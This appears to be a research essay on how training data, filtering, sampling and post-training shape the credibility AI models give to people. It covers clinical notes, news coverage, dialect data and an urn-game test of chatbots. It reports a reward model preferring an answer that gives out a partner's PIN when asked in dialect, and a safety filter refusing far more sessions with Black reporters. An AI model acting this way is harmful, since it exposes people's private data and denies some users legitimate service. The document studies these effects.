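Nobody checked whether the patients' accounts were accurate, so the study can't directly show that they got less credibility than they deserved. Some patients do lie, and some can't give a coherent account. Beach and colleagues accept this and don't accuse any individual clinician of bias. They also mention that "poor historian" may describe a clinician who took a poor history. Still, it is hard to see why Black patients with similar diagnoses and insurance should be so much worse at describing their symptoms. Prejudice, or bad communication between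 clinicians and Black patients, seems a more likely explanation.

These phrases are rare. An undermining phrase appeared in 0.82 per cent of notes and a supporting one in 0.26 per cent. Roughly 11 notes per 1,000 contained an undermining phrase for Black patients, compared with 7 per 1,000 for White patients. Beach and colleagues think they have found "the tip of an iceberg", since clinicians can also convey doubt by putting a patient's words in quotation marks, or by writing "she says she has a headache" instead of "she has a headache". Two smaller studies found more of the "she says" phrasing in notes about Black patients, and one of them also found more quotation marks. But Beach and colleagues counted neither, because clinicians often use them without meaning to express doubt, so it is unknown how often notes convey doubt in these ways.

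Walker, Love and colleagues (2025), in *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools*, examined intensive-care notes written at another hospital, in Boston, between 2001 and 2012. They found no clear difference between Black and White patients in how often clinicians expressed doubt. The rate of doubt markers was 1.06 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.27. This is compatible with Beach and colleagues' ratio of 1.16, which is the appropriate comparison because Walker and colleagues built their list of doubt markers from words that concern sincerity, like "adamant", "claimed" and "insists". The study included only 945 Black patients, so it could easily have missed a gap of that size. Other racial differences were clear. Asian patients had less than half the White rate of doubt markers, and Black patients had 1.16 times the White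 rate of stigmatising labels, such as "noncompliant" or "combative".

The gap by insurance was much larger. Self-paying patients had almost five times the rate of doubt markers of privately insured patients, although only 107 patients were self-paying. Patients with opioid addiction had nearly four times the rate of other patients. Men had 1.25 times the rate of women, contrary to earlier research. Walker and colleagues appear to have examined each characteristic separately, so these figures partly overlap, but they suggest that a study of race alone would miss a good deal of the disbelief in medical notes. Walker and colleagues also point out that clinicians copy passages from older notes. One doctor's doubt can therefore appear many times in a patient's file, and a model trained on the file will be trained on every copy.

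Hospitals keep their records private, so a general-purpose chatbot has probably been trained on few of them. Some specialised medical models do train on such records, including Clinical BERT, which was trained on the Boston hospital's notes and which Beach and colleagues adapted to find the doubting phrases. But most of a chatbot's training data comes from sources such as news stories, forums and blogs, and nobody seems to have counted doubt markers there according to who is speaking. The medical notes are an imperfect substitute for that count. A clinician usually knows the patient's race and is writing for colleagues, while people who argue on a forum often know nothing about each other. The web also contains plenty of complaints about doctors who don't listen. The figure of 1.29 may therefore not apply to web text, and a model trained on doubting notes may not reproduce the doubt.

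### Who gets recorded at all

Fricker uses the term pre-emptive testimonial injustice for cases where prejudice keeps people from being asked for their testimony at all. Since they never testified, no document records anyone disbelieving them, and researchers have no verbs that signal doubt, such as "claims" or "insists", to count. Researchers can detect this injustice only by looking at who appears in the record and who doesn't.

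Every five years, volunteers around the world code a single day's news for the Global Media Monitoring Project. *Who Makes the News?* (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, 2025) reports the results for 6 May 2025, which cover 30,049 stories in 94 countries. Women were 26 per cent of the people seen, heard or spoken about in newspapers, television and radio, up from 17 per cent in 1995. On news websites, which are more relevant to training data, they were 29 per cent.

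Women's share of the people in news stories depended heavily on their role. In newspapers and broadcasts, women were 42 per cent of people who spoke from personal experience but 23 per cent of experts. The corresponding figures online were 39 and 28 per cent. But journalists quoted the women and men in their stories at similar rates, 46 and 45 per cent respectively on news websites. So the gap arises mainly when journalists decide whom to include and in what role.

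Part of the gender gap in the news reflects who holds power. If most ministers are men, then most quotations from ministers will come from men, whatever journalists think of women. But this can't easily explain the whole gap. Women were 25 per cent of the lawyers and judges in newspapers and broadcasts, although a 2024 survey of 11 countries found that 47 per cent of lawyers were women. Macharia and colleagues estimate that real-world inequality does not explain 65 to 75 per cent of the gender inequality in the news. The unexplained part may not all be prejudice, since a statistical model can leave out other causes. There is also some evidence that journalists' choices matter. Women make up a larger share of the people in stories by women reporters than in stories by men, by five percentage points in newspapers and broadcasts and nine online, though women reporters may cover different subjects.

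News has a considerable influence on training data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that *C4*, a widely used collection of English web text, leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news. The worldwide figures may therefore exaggerate the gap in English training data, since women were 40 per cent of the people in North American newspapers and broadcasts. However, their share on news websites there has fallen by 13 percentage points in ten years.

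A model trained on this material is likely to predict that the next expert in a story will be a man. That does not necessarily mean it will give a woman's statement less weight once she has made it. The news counts are direct evidence only for the first of these effects.

The amount of training text varies even more by language than by gender. Most open training collections draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares each language's share of those pages with its share of the world's speakers. English accounts for 42.1 per cent of pages and 18.5 per cent of speakers. For Chinese, the figures are 5.6 and 14.3 per cent, and for Arabic 0.7 and 4.1 per cent. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English and is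 asking speakers of other languages to help widen its coverage.

*M-GATE* (2026) reports that Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but makes up only 0.010 per cent of Common Crawl, less than a hundredth of Czech's share. It attributes this to people in the Philippines mostly using English online. Filipinos may therefore have contributed a good deal to the training data in English, so a language's share is not a reliable measure of how much its speakers have said.

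Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, tried to measure the mismatch between offline strength and online presence for all 7,613 living languages. They based offline strength on a language's number of speakers and how reliably parents pass it on. About 27 per cent of languages were strong offline but weak online. Javanese, with more than 69 million speakers, has a far smaller presence on the main platforms than one would expect, while Icelandic, with about 320,000, has a disproportionately large one. Khanna and Li describe all of the roughly 2,000 languages that were strong offline but weak online as having millions of speakers. This must be wrong, because they counted a language as strong if it scored above the median, and the median language has only a few thousand speakers. The mismatch is real for Javanese and many others, but the 27 per cent figure overstates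 its extent.

These counts leave out most languages, because the software that Common Crawl uses to identify languages recognises only 160, about 2 per cent of the world's total. The published shares also count only the main language of each page. *CommonLID* (2026) found that such software still performs poorly on web text in many languages. Developers also use it to sort their data, so a page whose language it misidentifies may end up in the wrong collection or in none.

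When a language is missing from the training data, the result seems closer to hermeneutical injustice, or to plain bad service, than to a credibility deficit. Khanna and Li do see a credibility deficit, arguing that if a system processes a question in Swahili less well than the same question in English, it in effect treats the Swahili speaker's testimony as less reliable. But a listener with poor Swahili who misses half of what somebody says hasn't disbelieved them. The connection with credibility is less direct. If a community has written little of the text about itself, the model learns about it mainly from outsiders, including any who think its members unreliable, and the training data contains few of the members' own accounts to counter what outsiders say.

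A dialect can be scarce in training data even when it belongs to a widely represented language. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, in a dozen open training collections. Software that estimates whether a text is in the dialect identified it in 0.0009 to 0.18 per cent of documents, depending on the collection, or about one in 110,000 to one in 550. The lowest figure comes from a collection that keeps only educational pages.

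Much of even this small amount was not authentic dialect. Three native speakers of the dialect, all with training in linguistics, read about a thousand of the texts. They found features of the dialect in only 45 per cent of the texts that the software had classified with the lowest confidence, and in 23 per cent of those classified with the highest. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or of rappers' names. When a text did contain the dialect, the readers judged about half the time that a native speaker probably hadn't written it. Most of those texts didn't look human-written, and others were companies' social media posts in imitation slang. At least 12 per cent of the supposed dialect documents in *C4* overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics.

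The true share of everyday African American speech is therefore probably even lower than the measured share, although the software may also have missed some genuine examples. As with Tagalog, a low share doesn't mean that few Black Americans wrote any of the text, since many write in mainstream English. But it does mean that a model learns how Black Americans talk largely from song lyrics, advertisements and spam. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media. This makes the problem worse, because social media is one of the places where people describe their own lives in their own words.

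### What the filters remove

The developers of *C4* deleted every page that contained a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. Deas and colleagues found that the list removed about 8 per cent of all documents but 37 per cent of those that software had identified as African American Language. More recent filters use trained models instead of word lists, but 13 of the 16 they tested were still more likely to discard text in African American Language than text in mainstream White English.

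Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, asked whether filters also treat some groups differently when a text mentions them. They selected English sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned a gender identity, a nationality or a named person whose details they could look up. They ran four filters that developers have used on training data. Hatebase is a list of slurs, Shutterstock is the list of sexual words behind *C4*, and Dolma and HateBERT are small models that detect abusive language. They also ran three guardrails, Llama-Guard, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, which are models that check a chatbot's conversations while people are using it. Guardrails don't remove training data, but they can block users' questions and the chatbot's answers.

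The table shows the percentage of sentences that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase (filter) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Shutterstock (filter) | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Dolma (filter) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT (filter) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
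| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often. Their figures support this for the three guardrails but for only one of the four filters, the list of sexual words. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, and Dolma and HateBERT flagged the two at similar rates. Since the guardrails act after training, the evidence that filtering removes these groups from training data comes almost entirely from one word list.

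The percentages also don't measure how much text about each group a filter would delete from the web. Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated them on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. In such a sample, a figure of 99.3 per cent means that the sexual word list flagged nearly all the Central American mentions that any filter flagged, not that it would delete nearly every mention of Central Americans. But the four filters' rates for men add up to only 77 per cent, which is impossible if every sentence triggered at least one of them. The exact sample is therefore unclear, though it contained far more flagged sentences than ordinary web text does.

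The figures also don't control for what the sentences were about. Pornographic and escort websites often label women by nationality, and several of the sentences that Stranisci and colleagues reproduce are advertisements for sex work. If many of the Central American mentions came from such pages, the high rates would reflect how the web portrays Central American women more than any prejudice in the filters. Comparing sentences on the same subject that mention different groups would help settle this.

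Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of what the guardrails flagged. Some of the flags were clear mistakes, such as Dolma's flagging of a sentence about how clinicians scrape the skin off a wart to examine it. But there were only two readers, and their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance. Stranisci and colleagues also deliberately included many hard cases, on which the systems disagreed, so the percentages probably exaggerate the usual error rate. Some of the reasons for keeping a sentence were also generous. One reader wanted to keep an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented.

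A larger difficulty in drawing conclusions about testimonial injustice is that a sentence mentioning a transgender woman may come from her, from a journalist or from somebody who hates her, and deleting the hateful sentence does her no injustice. When Stranisci and colleagues sorted the readers' reasons for keeping sentences, only 16 fell under first-person testimony, compared with 76 under practical information and 54 under political viewpoints. The audit therefore contains very little direct evidence about the loss of people's own accounts. That loss is still a reasonable worry, because people describing a sexual assault or a gynaecological illness often need words on the list, and filtering by those words can't separate their accounts from pornography.

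Developers still have good reasons to filter. The raw crawl includes pornography and hate forums, and the forums are likely to contain the prejudiced disbelief that models might learn. Deas and colleagues found that the *C4* word list removed many texts that their readers considered stereotyping or inappropriate. Readers still considered about a quarter of the remaining texts in the dialect stereotyping, though they hardly ever agreed on which ones. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier work in which filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce unsafe text but somewhat reduced their general performance. Removing the filters would bring back some first-person accounts, along with a great deal of abuse directed at the same people.

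Better filters would help, especially ones that evaluate whole passages instead of single words, but they can't supply text that the web lacks. In Deas and colleagues' tests, most filters were more likely to keep transcripts of ordinary conversation in African American Language than song lyrics or tweets. Few such transcripts exist on the web, so relaxing the filters would mostly add more lyrics and tweets.

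## How training and sampling weaken or strengthen a pattern in the data

Training and sampling can change the strength of a prejudiced pattern that survives the filters. Suppose the training data contains "the patient claims" more often for one group of patients than for another. If the model's text shows a difference of about the same size, the model has reproduced the pattern. A larger difference is called bias amplification, and a smaller one is also possible. Kay and colleagues' argument depends only on reproduction, although their term "amplified testimonial injustice" suggests that the model strengthens the pattern. Correcting reproduction usually means changing what the model learns, whereas some amplification comes from settings that a developer can change quickly.

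### Why pretraining should reproduce a pattern

Pretraining penalises a model for ignoring a pattern in its data, as the earlier example of "reports" and "claims" showed. It also penalises exaggeration, so a model does best by matching the frequencies in the data. Suppose that the next word after "the doctor said that" is "he" in 60 cases out of 100 and "she" in 40. A model that gives the two words those probabilities receives an average penalty of 0.673. Exaggerating the pattern to 69 and 31 per cent raises the penalty to 0.692, almost as much as the 0.693 for giving each word 50 per cent.

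*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes pretraining as producing a model whose distribution matches its data. Most chatbots write one token at a time, and Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Gets Unmasked?* that for these chatbots, sampling without adjustment draws exactly from what the model has learned. A pretrained model should therefore repeat group differences in the data at about their original size.

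There is good evidence that models pick up stereotypes this way. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 saved copies of open models from different points in training. They used pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and recorded which sentence each model rated as more probable. In one model with a billion weights, the preference for stereotypes rose mostly within the first 7 per cent of pretraining, while the model was acquiring basic language ability. Models also tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly if its words occurred together more often in the training data. This is a correlation between rankings, however, so it doesn't show that stereotypes are as strong in the output as in the data.

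In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a huge public collection of captioned pictures. Simple counts of how often things appeared together in the collection predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in two models, including the image generator Stable Diffusion. That is a large share for such a crude method, but other causes may account for the rest.

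### What temperature does

Developers often adjust a model's probabilities before picking each token, because unadjusted sampling sometimes produces odd words. The commonest adjustment is temperature, *T*. Software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

A temperature of *T* = 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Lower values make likely tokens even more likely, and higher values move the probabilities closer together. As *T* approaches 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which programmers call greedy decoding.

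The table shows two invented cases. The first is the 60/40 split between "he" and "she". In the second, a model writing medical notes chooses between "reports" and "claims". At *T* = 1 it picks "claims" in 100 of 1,000 notes for group A and about 125 of 1,000 for group B. The group B figure is set to match the odds ratio of 1.29 that Beach and colleagues found for undermining phrases about Black patients. Doubt markers are much rarer in real notes.

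| Temperature | "He"/"she" split | "Claims" per 1,000 notes, group A | "Claims" per 1,000 notes, group B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60/40 | 100 | 125 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 69/31 | 12 | 20 | 1.66 |
| Greedy | 100/0 | 0 | 0 | None |

With two options, the rule raises the odds to the power 1/*T*, and so raises the odds ratio between the groups to the same power. At *T* = 0.5, the odds ratio is squared, from 1.29 to about 1.66. But the lower temperature also makes the rarer word rarer for both groups. The number of slights falls from 225 to 32 in 2,000 notes, and the gap between the groups falls from 25 to 8 per 1,000 notes. A study that reported only the odds ratio would show amplification, although most patients in group B would surely prefer the results at the lower temperature.

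The result is much worse if the groups' probabilities fall on opposite sides of 50 per cent. Suppose a model, given the same description of chest pain, has a 55 per cent chance of advising a man to go to hospital and a 45 per cent chance of advising a woman to go. With greedy decoding, it would advise every man to go and would not advise any woman to go.

Another common adjustment, top-*p* sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to a chosen total such as 90 per cent. In the invented notes, "reports" reaches 90 per cent by itself for group A, so the software drops "claims". For group B, "reports" reaches only 87.5 per cent, so "claims" stays. Although the original difference was modest, the software now never uses "claims" for group A but uses it one time in eight for group B. I chose the numbers to fall on either side of the cut-off, and real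 cases will rarely be so neat.

In practice, these adjustments often matter less than the formulas suggest. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used the open model OLMo 7B and two post-trained versions of it to generate more than 3 million texts about people in 220 occupations. They compared unadjusted sampling with three common adjustments, including *T* = 0.7. For each model, the adjustments and the choice of prompt together explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in how often the texts were about women. This is not very surprising, since *T* = 0.7 turns a 60/40 split into only 64/36. Che and colleagues found that even greedy decoding raised the share of women in stories by the chatbot model Qwen2.5 only slightly, from 78.6 to 81.7 per cent. However, shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over many occupations.

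The effect can be much larger in diffusion language models, a newer kind that starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds. One such model, LLaDA, by default drafts a word for every blank and keeps the drafts it rates most probable, so it is more likely to discard a low-probability "she" and draft that word again. Filling in the most probable words first also tends to set up a story that suits a man before any pronoun appears. Che and colleagues found that LLaDA gave a 66 per cent probability to a story's manager being a woman, yet wrote a female manager in only 21 per cent of stories, and that raising the temperature barely helped.

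### Measuring bias amplification

The usual measure of bias amplification comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), a study of programs that label photographs. For each activity, amplification is the majority gender's share of the people doing it in a program's labels for new pictures, minus its share in the training pictures. Women were 66 per cent of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84 per cent in the program's labels, an amplification of 18 percentage points. The average over all activities was 5 points. Some amplification was to be expected because these programs always output their highest-scoring answer, much as in greedy decoding.

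*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) adapted the measure for Stable Diffusion. Amplification is |*G* − 50| − |*D* − 50|, where *G* is the percentage of women in generated pictures of an occupation and *D* is the percentage in the training pictures. If women appear in 25 per cent of an occupation's training pictures and 10 per cent of its generated pictures, amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points.

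"The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation" compares the gender ratios in a model's pictures of 62 occupations with those in its training data. It first found that the model amplified gender imbalances by an average of 12.57 percentage points. But the prompts were short and never mentioned gender, whereas most training captions did, especially when the person's gender was unusual for the job. Captions specified the gender of 68 per cent of female mechanics and 30 per cent of male ones. A count of all training pictures of mechanics therefore includes many women whom the model learned to associate with "female mechanic" rather than "mechanic". Amplification shrank as the captions and prompts became more alike.

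| Comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| Training captions reused as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates amplification a little, since a model prompted with "female mechanic" will nearly always generate a woman. For reused captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. The low figures are the right ones for judging whether the model learned a stronger stereotype than its data contained, and it seems that it mostly didn't. But somebody who types "a photo of an engineer" still gets a higher proportion of men than appears in the training pictures of engineers, and the first figure is more relevant to the effect on that person.

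*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) takes the opposite view, that studies typically find larger biases in models' outputs than in the training data or the people who wrote it. The results of Seshadri and colleagues are a reason to be cautious about such studies, because most of the reported amplification can come from a careless comparison. Comparing a model with real-world statistics also can't show whether the model exaggerated its data or copied data that was already exaggerated, as Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) point out in *How I Met Your Bias*. Language models' preference for text written by language models is harder to dismiss, because they are unlikely to have learned this bias from human writing.

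Some amplification in image generators does seem real, and much of it comes from the guidance scale, their nearest counterpart to temperature. At each denoising step, the software makes one prediction with the user's request and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. A higher scale exaggerates it more, which gives pictures that fit the request better but vary less. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) note that earlier measurements of amplification used a single scale, and they test five scales on 33 occupations. With the recent model FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 points depending on the scale.

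In FLUX.2, guidance exaggerated the real-world majority in 96 per cent of tests on mostly male occupations, compared with 40 per cent of tests on mostly female ones. Kim and colleagues think this is because the prediction made without a request leans female, so subtracting it pushes the picture towards a man. When they corrected that lean, the difference shrank, which supports their explanation.

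Even the number of denoising steps affects bias. Roos and colleagues found that changing it moved the share of men in Stable Diffusion's portraits of lawyers between 94.9 and 98.7 per cent. In smaller models that they trained on data with a known imbalance, some settings made the bias weaker than in the data and others made it stronger.

For text, the closest comparison is by Thaler and colleagues, who could search OLMo's training data as well as its output. Across occupations, the balance between men and women was on average 25 points away from an even split in the data and 35 points away in the pretrained model's texts. Some of that rise may come from the counting method. In the data, they counted gendered words near the name of an occupation, but in the output they counted whole texts and discarded any that mixed male and female words, which can exaggerate a majority. If each text contains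 two gendered words, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of being male, 69 per cent of the unmixed texts are male. The distortion is probably smaller than that, because most real texts discuss only one person. The captions problem may also apply here, since writers have more reason to mention a plumber's sex when she is a woman.

### What post-training changes

The argument that a model should match its data applies only to pretraining. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that when developers then train the model on human ratings, they reward it for giving high-scoring answers with high probability, regardless of how often those answers appear in the data. After that, even unadjusted sampling no longer reproduces the original pattern.

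*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) calculates how strong this effect can be. In the standard method, a setting called β controls how far the model may move from its pretrained version. If a share *p* of raters prefer an answer, ideal training gives that answer a probability proportional to its pretrained probability times *p*^(1/β). This has the same form as the temperature rule, but it sharpens the raters' preferences, not the frequencies in the data. Suppose the pretrained model finds two answers equally likely and 60 per cent of raters prefer the first. With β = 0.1, the trained model would give the first answer about 98 per cent of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal, but it could still turn raters' slight preference for one way of speaking into a strong one in the model.

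Developers usually train a chatbot using a reward model, a program that learns from human raters' choices to score answers automatically. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language. They used software to rewrite 1,843 test questions and their answers in the dialect, then checked how often each reward model still preferred the better answer. All 17 did worse on the dialect versions, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when a question in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred an answer that gave out a PIN when the same question was in the dialect.

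All 17 reward models also scored mainstream answers above dialect ones, even when the question was in the dialect. The software's translations may be partly responsible. Speakers of the dialect had rated similar translations as only moderately natural, and a reward model might be penalising awkward writing. On pairs written by people, six reward models favoured the mainstream version and nine the dialect version, mostly by small margins. These pairs were mainly tweets with no question attached, so they are not an ideal test either.

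*The Dialect Tax* (2026) also found no uniform penalty. Most of the reward models it tested responded to dialect, but every one of them changed its preference with the task. On average they favoured mainstream English for algorithm problems and, more weakly, African American Language for logic and planning, so it is hard to predict how a chatbot trained on such scores will behave. A preference for mainstream answers is also different from disbelieving people who speak the dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

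Safety training acts on slurs and stereotypes more directly, but it can overreach. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored single words as answers to a request for the greatest thing ever. One reward model put slurs and words like "murderers" near the bottom, as its developers presumably wanted. But two reward models also gave low scores to words that name minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The paper attributes this to the words appearing disproportionately in the unsafe examples that raters reject. If that is right, the reward models learned from training against abuse to penalize mentions of the people it was meant to protect.

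Safety training seems to make models respond more to explicit statements of identity than to subtler signs of it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open models the same tasks with either a statement that the user was a Black man or an instruction written in African American Language. The statement made the models refuse more often, while the dialect reduced refusals almost to zero. Haq and Saldías attribute this to safety training, though they tested only finished models and used a single stylised sentence for the dialect.

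Studies disagree about how much post-training changes the stereotypes themselves. Thaler and colleagues found large changes. One post-trained version of OLMo wrote about women more than men in most occupations, reversing the pattern in its original data, though manual jobs still had relatively few women. This may be partly because the answers raters had accepted were more balanced between men and women than those they had rejected. But the pretrained model could only continue unfinished sentences, so it received different prompts from the post-trained one, and post-training may not explain the whole change.

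Yahia and colleagues, by contrast, found that post-training changed models' preference for stereotyped sentences only slightly. But they measured the probability models assigned to sentences other people had written, whereas Thaler and colleagues counted what models wrote when prompted. Both results could be right if post-training mostly changes what a model writes and leaves many of its underlying associations in place. Testimonial injustice could then persist, because a chatbot that had stopped writing insulting things about a group could still give its members' reports less weight.

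### Why the training data doesn't settle the output

Two models trained on the same data with the same method can still differ. Yahia and colleagues compared ten small models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. On one test, the models' overall preference for stereotypes varied by about 4 percentage points, but their preference for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. The effects of changing the data were also hard to predict. Leaving out the discussion site Reddit weakened gender stereotypes on both tests they used, but it raised the scores for race on one test and lowered them on the other.

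Researchers therefore cannot use the odds ratio of 1.29 from the hospital notes to predict how a chatbot trained on them would treat Black patients. Greedy decoding or a safety rule might keep the chatbot from ever writing "claims", but it might still advise those patients differently. It might also penalise their way of speaking because of its raters' judgements, whatever the notes contained. Researchers have to test the finished chatbot under the settings its users get, by giving it reports from different people and measuring how much weight it gives each one.

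## How much weight chatbots give to reports from different people

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, tested how recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic respond to reports, changing only the description of the person reporting. One model ignored reports from people described as Black far more often than reports from people described as white. But when it took a report into account, it gave slightly more weight to those from Black reporters. If the model had simply learned from its training data to treat Black speakers as less credible, it shouldn't show this pattern.

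### The urn game

The test adapts a game that psychologists have used since the 1960s to study how people weigh evidence. It uses two urns of coloured chips. A share *p* of the chips in the red urn are red, and the same share of the chips in the blue urn are blue, with *p* greater than one half. The software picks an urn and shows the model one chip from it. A simulated participant then draws a chip from the same urn and announces its colour. This participant tells the truth 80 per cent of the time, but the model isn't told that figure or shown the second chip. The model has to rate the participant's reliability from 0 to 1 and then give a probability that the urn is the red one.

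The right weight for the report depends on the participant's reliability, *q*. If the urn is red, the participant can announce "red" by drawing a red chip and telling the truth, or by drawing a blue chip and misreporting it. The probability is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If the urn is blue, the probability is (1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*). The report is worth the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

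ℓ(*q*) = log { [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)] / [(1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)] }

A hearer who reasons correctly adds this number to the log-odds of the red urn. If the urns are equally likely at first and *p* is 0.7, a red chip raises the probability of the red urn from 50 to 70 per cent. If the participant then reports a red chip too, a perfectly reliable report would raise the probability to 84 per cent, as a second red chip would, and a report of reliability 0.8 would raise it to 79 per cent. When a model's estimate of the reliability is 0.5, the report carries no weight and the probability stays at 70 per cent, because "red" is then equally likely from either urn.

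Arnold and colleagues used 22 descriptions of the participant. One was just "another participant", and four added an irrelevant detail, such as being left-handed. Nine used a single word for a race, ethnicity or nationality, as in "a French participant". The other eight were the combinations of Black or white, male or female, and professor or elementary-school pupil. The researchers tested ten configurations, each a model at a particular level of reasoning effort (how much working it does before answering), and ran 30 sessions per description in each, for a total of 6,600. They drew the chips and reports independently of the descriptions, so a consistent difference between two descriptions must come from the wording. In nine of the ten configurations, the models did the arithmetic almost perfectly, so the descriptions could only have an effect through the stated reliability.

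### Ignoring a report and distrusting it

The models often gave a reliability of exactly 0.5. Arnold and colleagues treat this as a separate choice, which they call declining to assess the reporter, because extreme distrust should also have produced some answers slightly above 0.5. At most 1.4 per cent of sessions in any configuration fell between 0.5 and 0.6. They call the wider effect invisibilization, a term from Latin America for leaving Afro-descendant and Indigenous people out of the categories a society uses to count its people.

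Let π be the share of sessions in which a model declines, and *d* its average trust when it does assess the reporter. A decline counts as 0.5, so:

overall trust = (1 − π)*d* + π × ½ = *d* − π(*d* − ½)

The last term, the loss from declines, was most unequal in GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two OpenAI models, at high reasoning effort. Luna declined 46 per cent of the time for Black reporters and 9 per cent for white ones. When it did give an assessment, its average trust was 0.85 for Black reporters and 0.81 for white ones. The loss was therefore about 0.46 × 0.35 = 0.16 for Black reporters and 0.09 × 0.31 = 0.03 for white ones, which left overall trust at 0.69 and 0.78.

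Auditors commonly discard declines, and one who did so here would conclude that Luna slightly favours Black people. An auditor who compared overall trust would find a gap of 0.09, which understates the effect of the declines because Luna's higher trust in the Black people it did assess offsets part of it. In one comparison, the offset is complete. Luna declined 27 per cent of the time for a Black male professor and 10 per cent for a white one, yet overall trust was 0.77 for both. Its trust when it did assess them must therefore have been about 0.87 and 0.80 respectively.

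The professors resemble Kelly, the lawyer in Luzzi's example, whose colleague has two prejudices that cancel out. But Kelly gets the right amount of credibility every time, whereas the professors' treatment evens out only over many sessions. A Black professor whose report Luna ignores gains nothing when Luna gives another Black professor extra trust.

### Differences between models

The main figures come from one model, and the other models behaved very differently. The table pools five Black and five white descriptions, with 150 sessions for each group in each configuration.

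| Model and effort | Declined, Black | Declined, white | Trust when assessed, Black | Trust when assessed, white | Overall gap (Black minus white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 34% | 13% | 0.84 | 0.81 | −0.044 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 | −0.094 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 | +0.055 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 30% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.017 |
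| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 15% | 13% | 0.79 | 0.77 | +0.013 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 0% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.89 | +0.033 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 | +0.050 |

Terra, OpenAI's larger model, reversed the pattern, declining more often for white reporters, though at high effort the difference was only 3 points. Haiku ignored about three-quarters of all reporters. Opus never declined and gave Black reporters more trust. In five of these nine configurations, Black reporters fared better overall. The tenth configuration, Claude Fable 5.1, doesn't fit the table because a safety filter refused 54 per cent of its sessions before the model produced an answer. The filter refused 66 per cent of sessions with Black reporters and 41 per cent with white ones.

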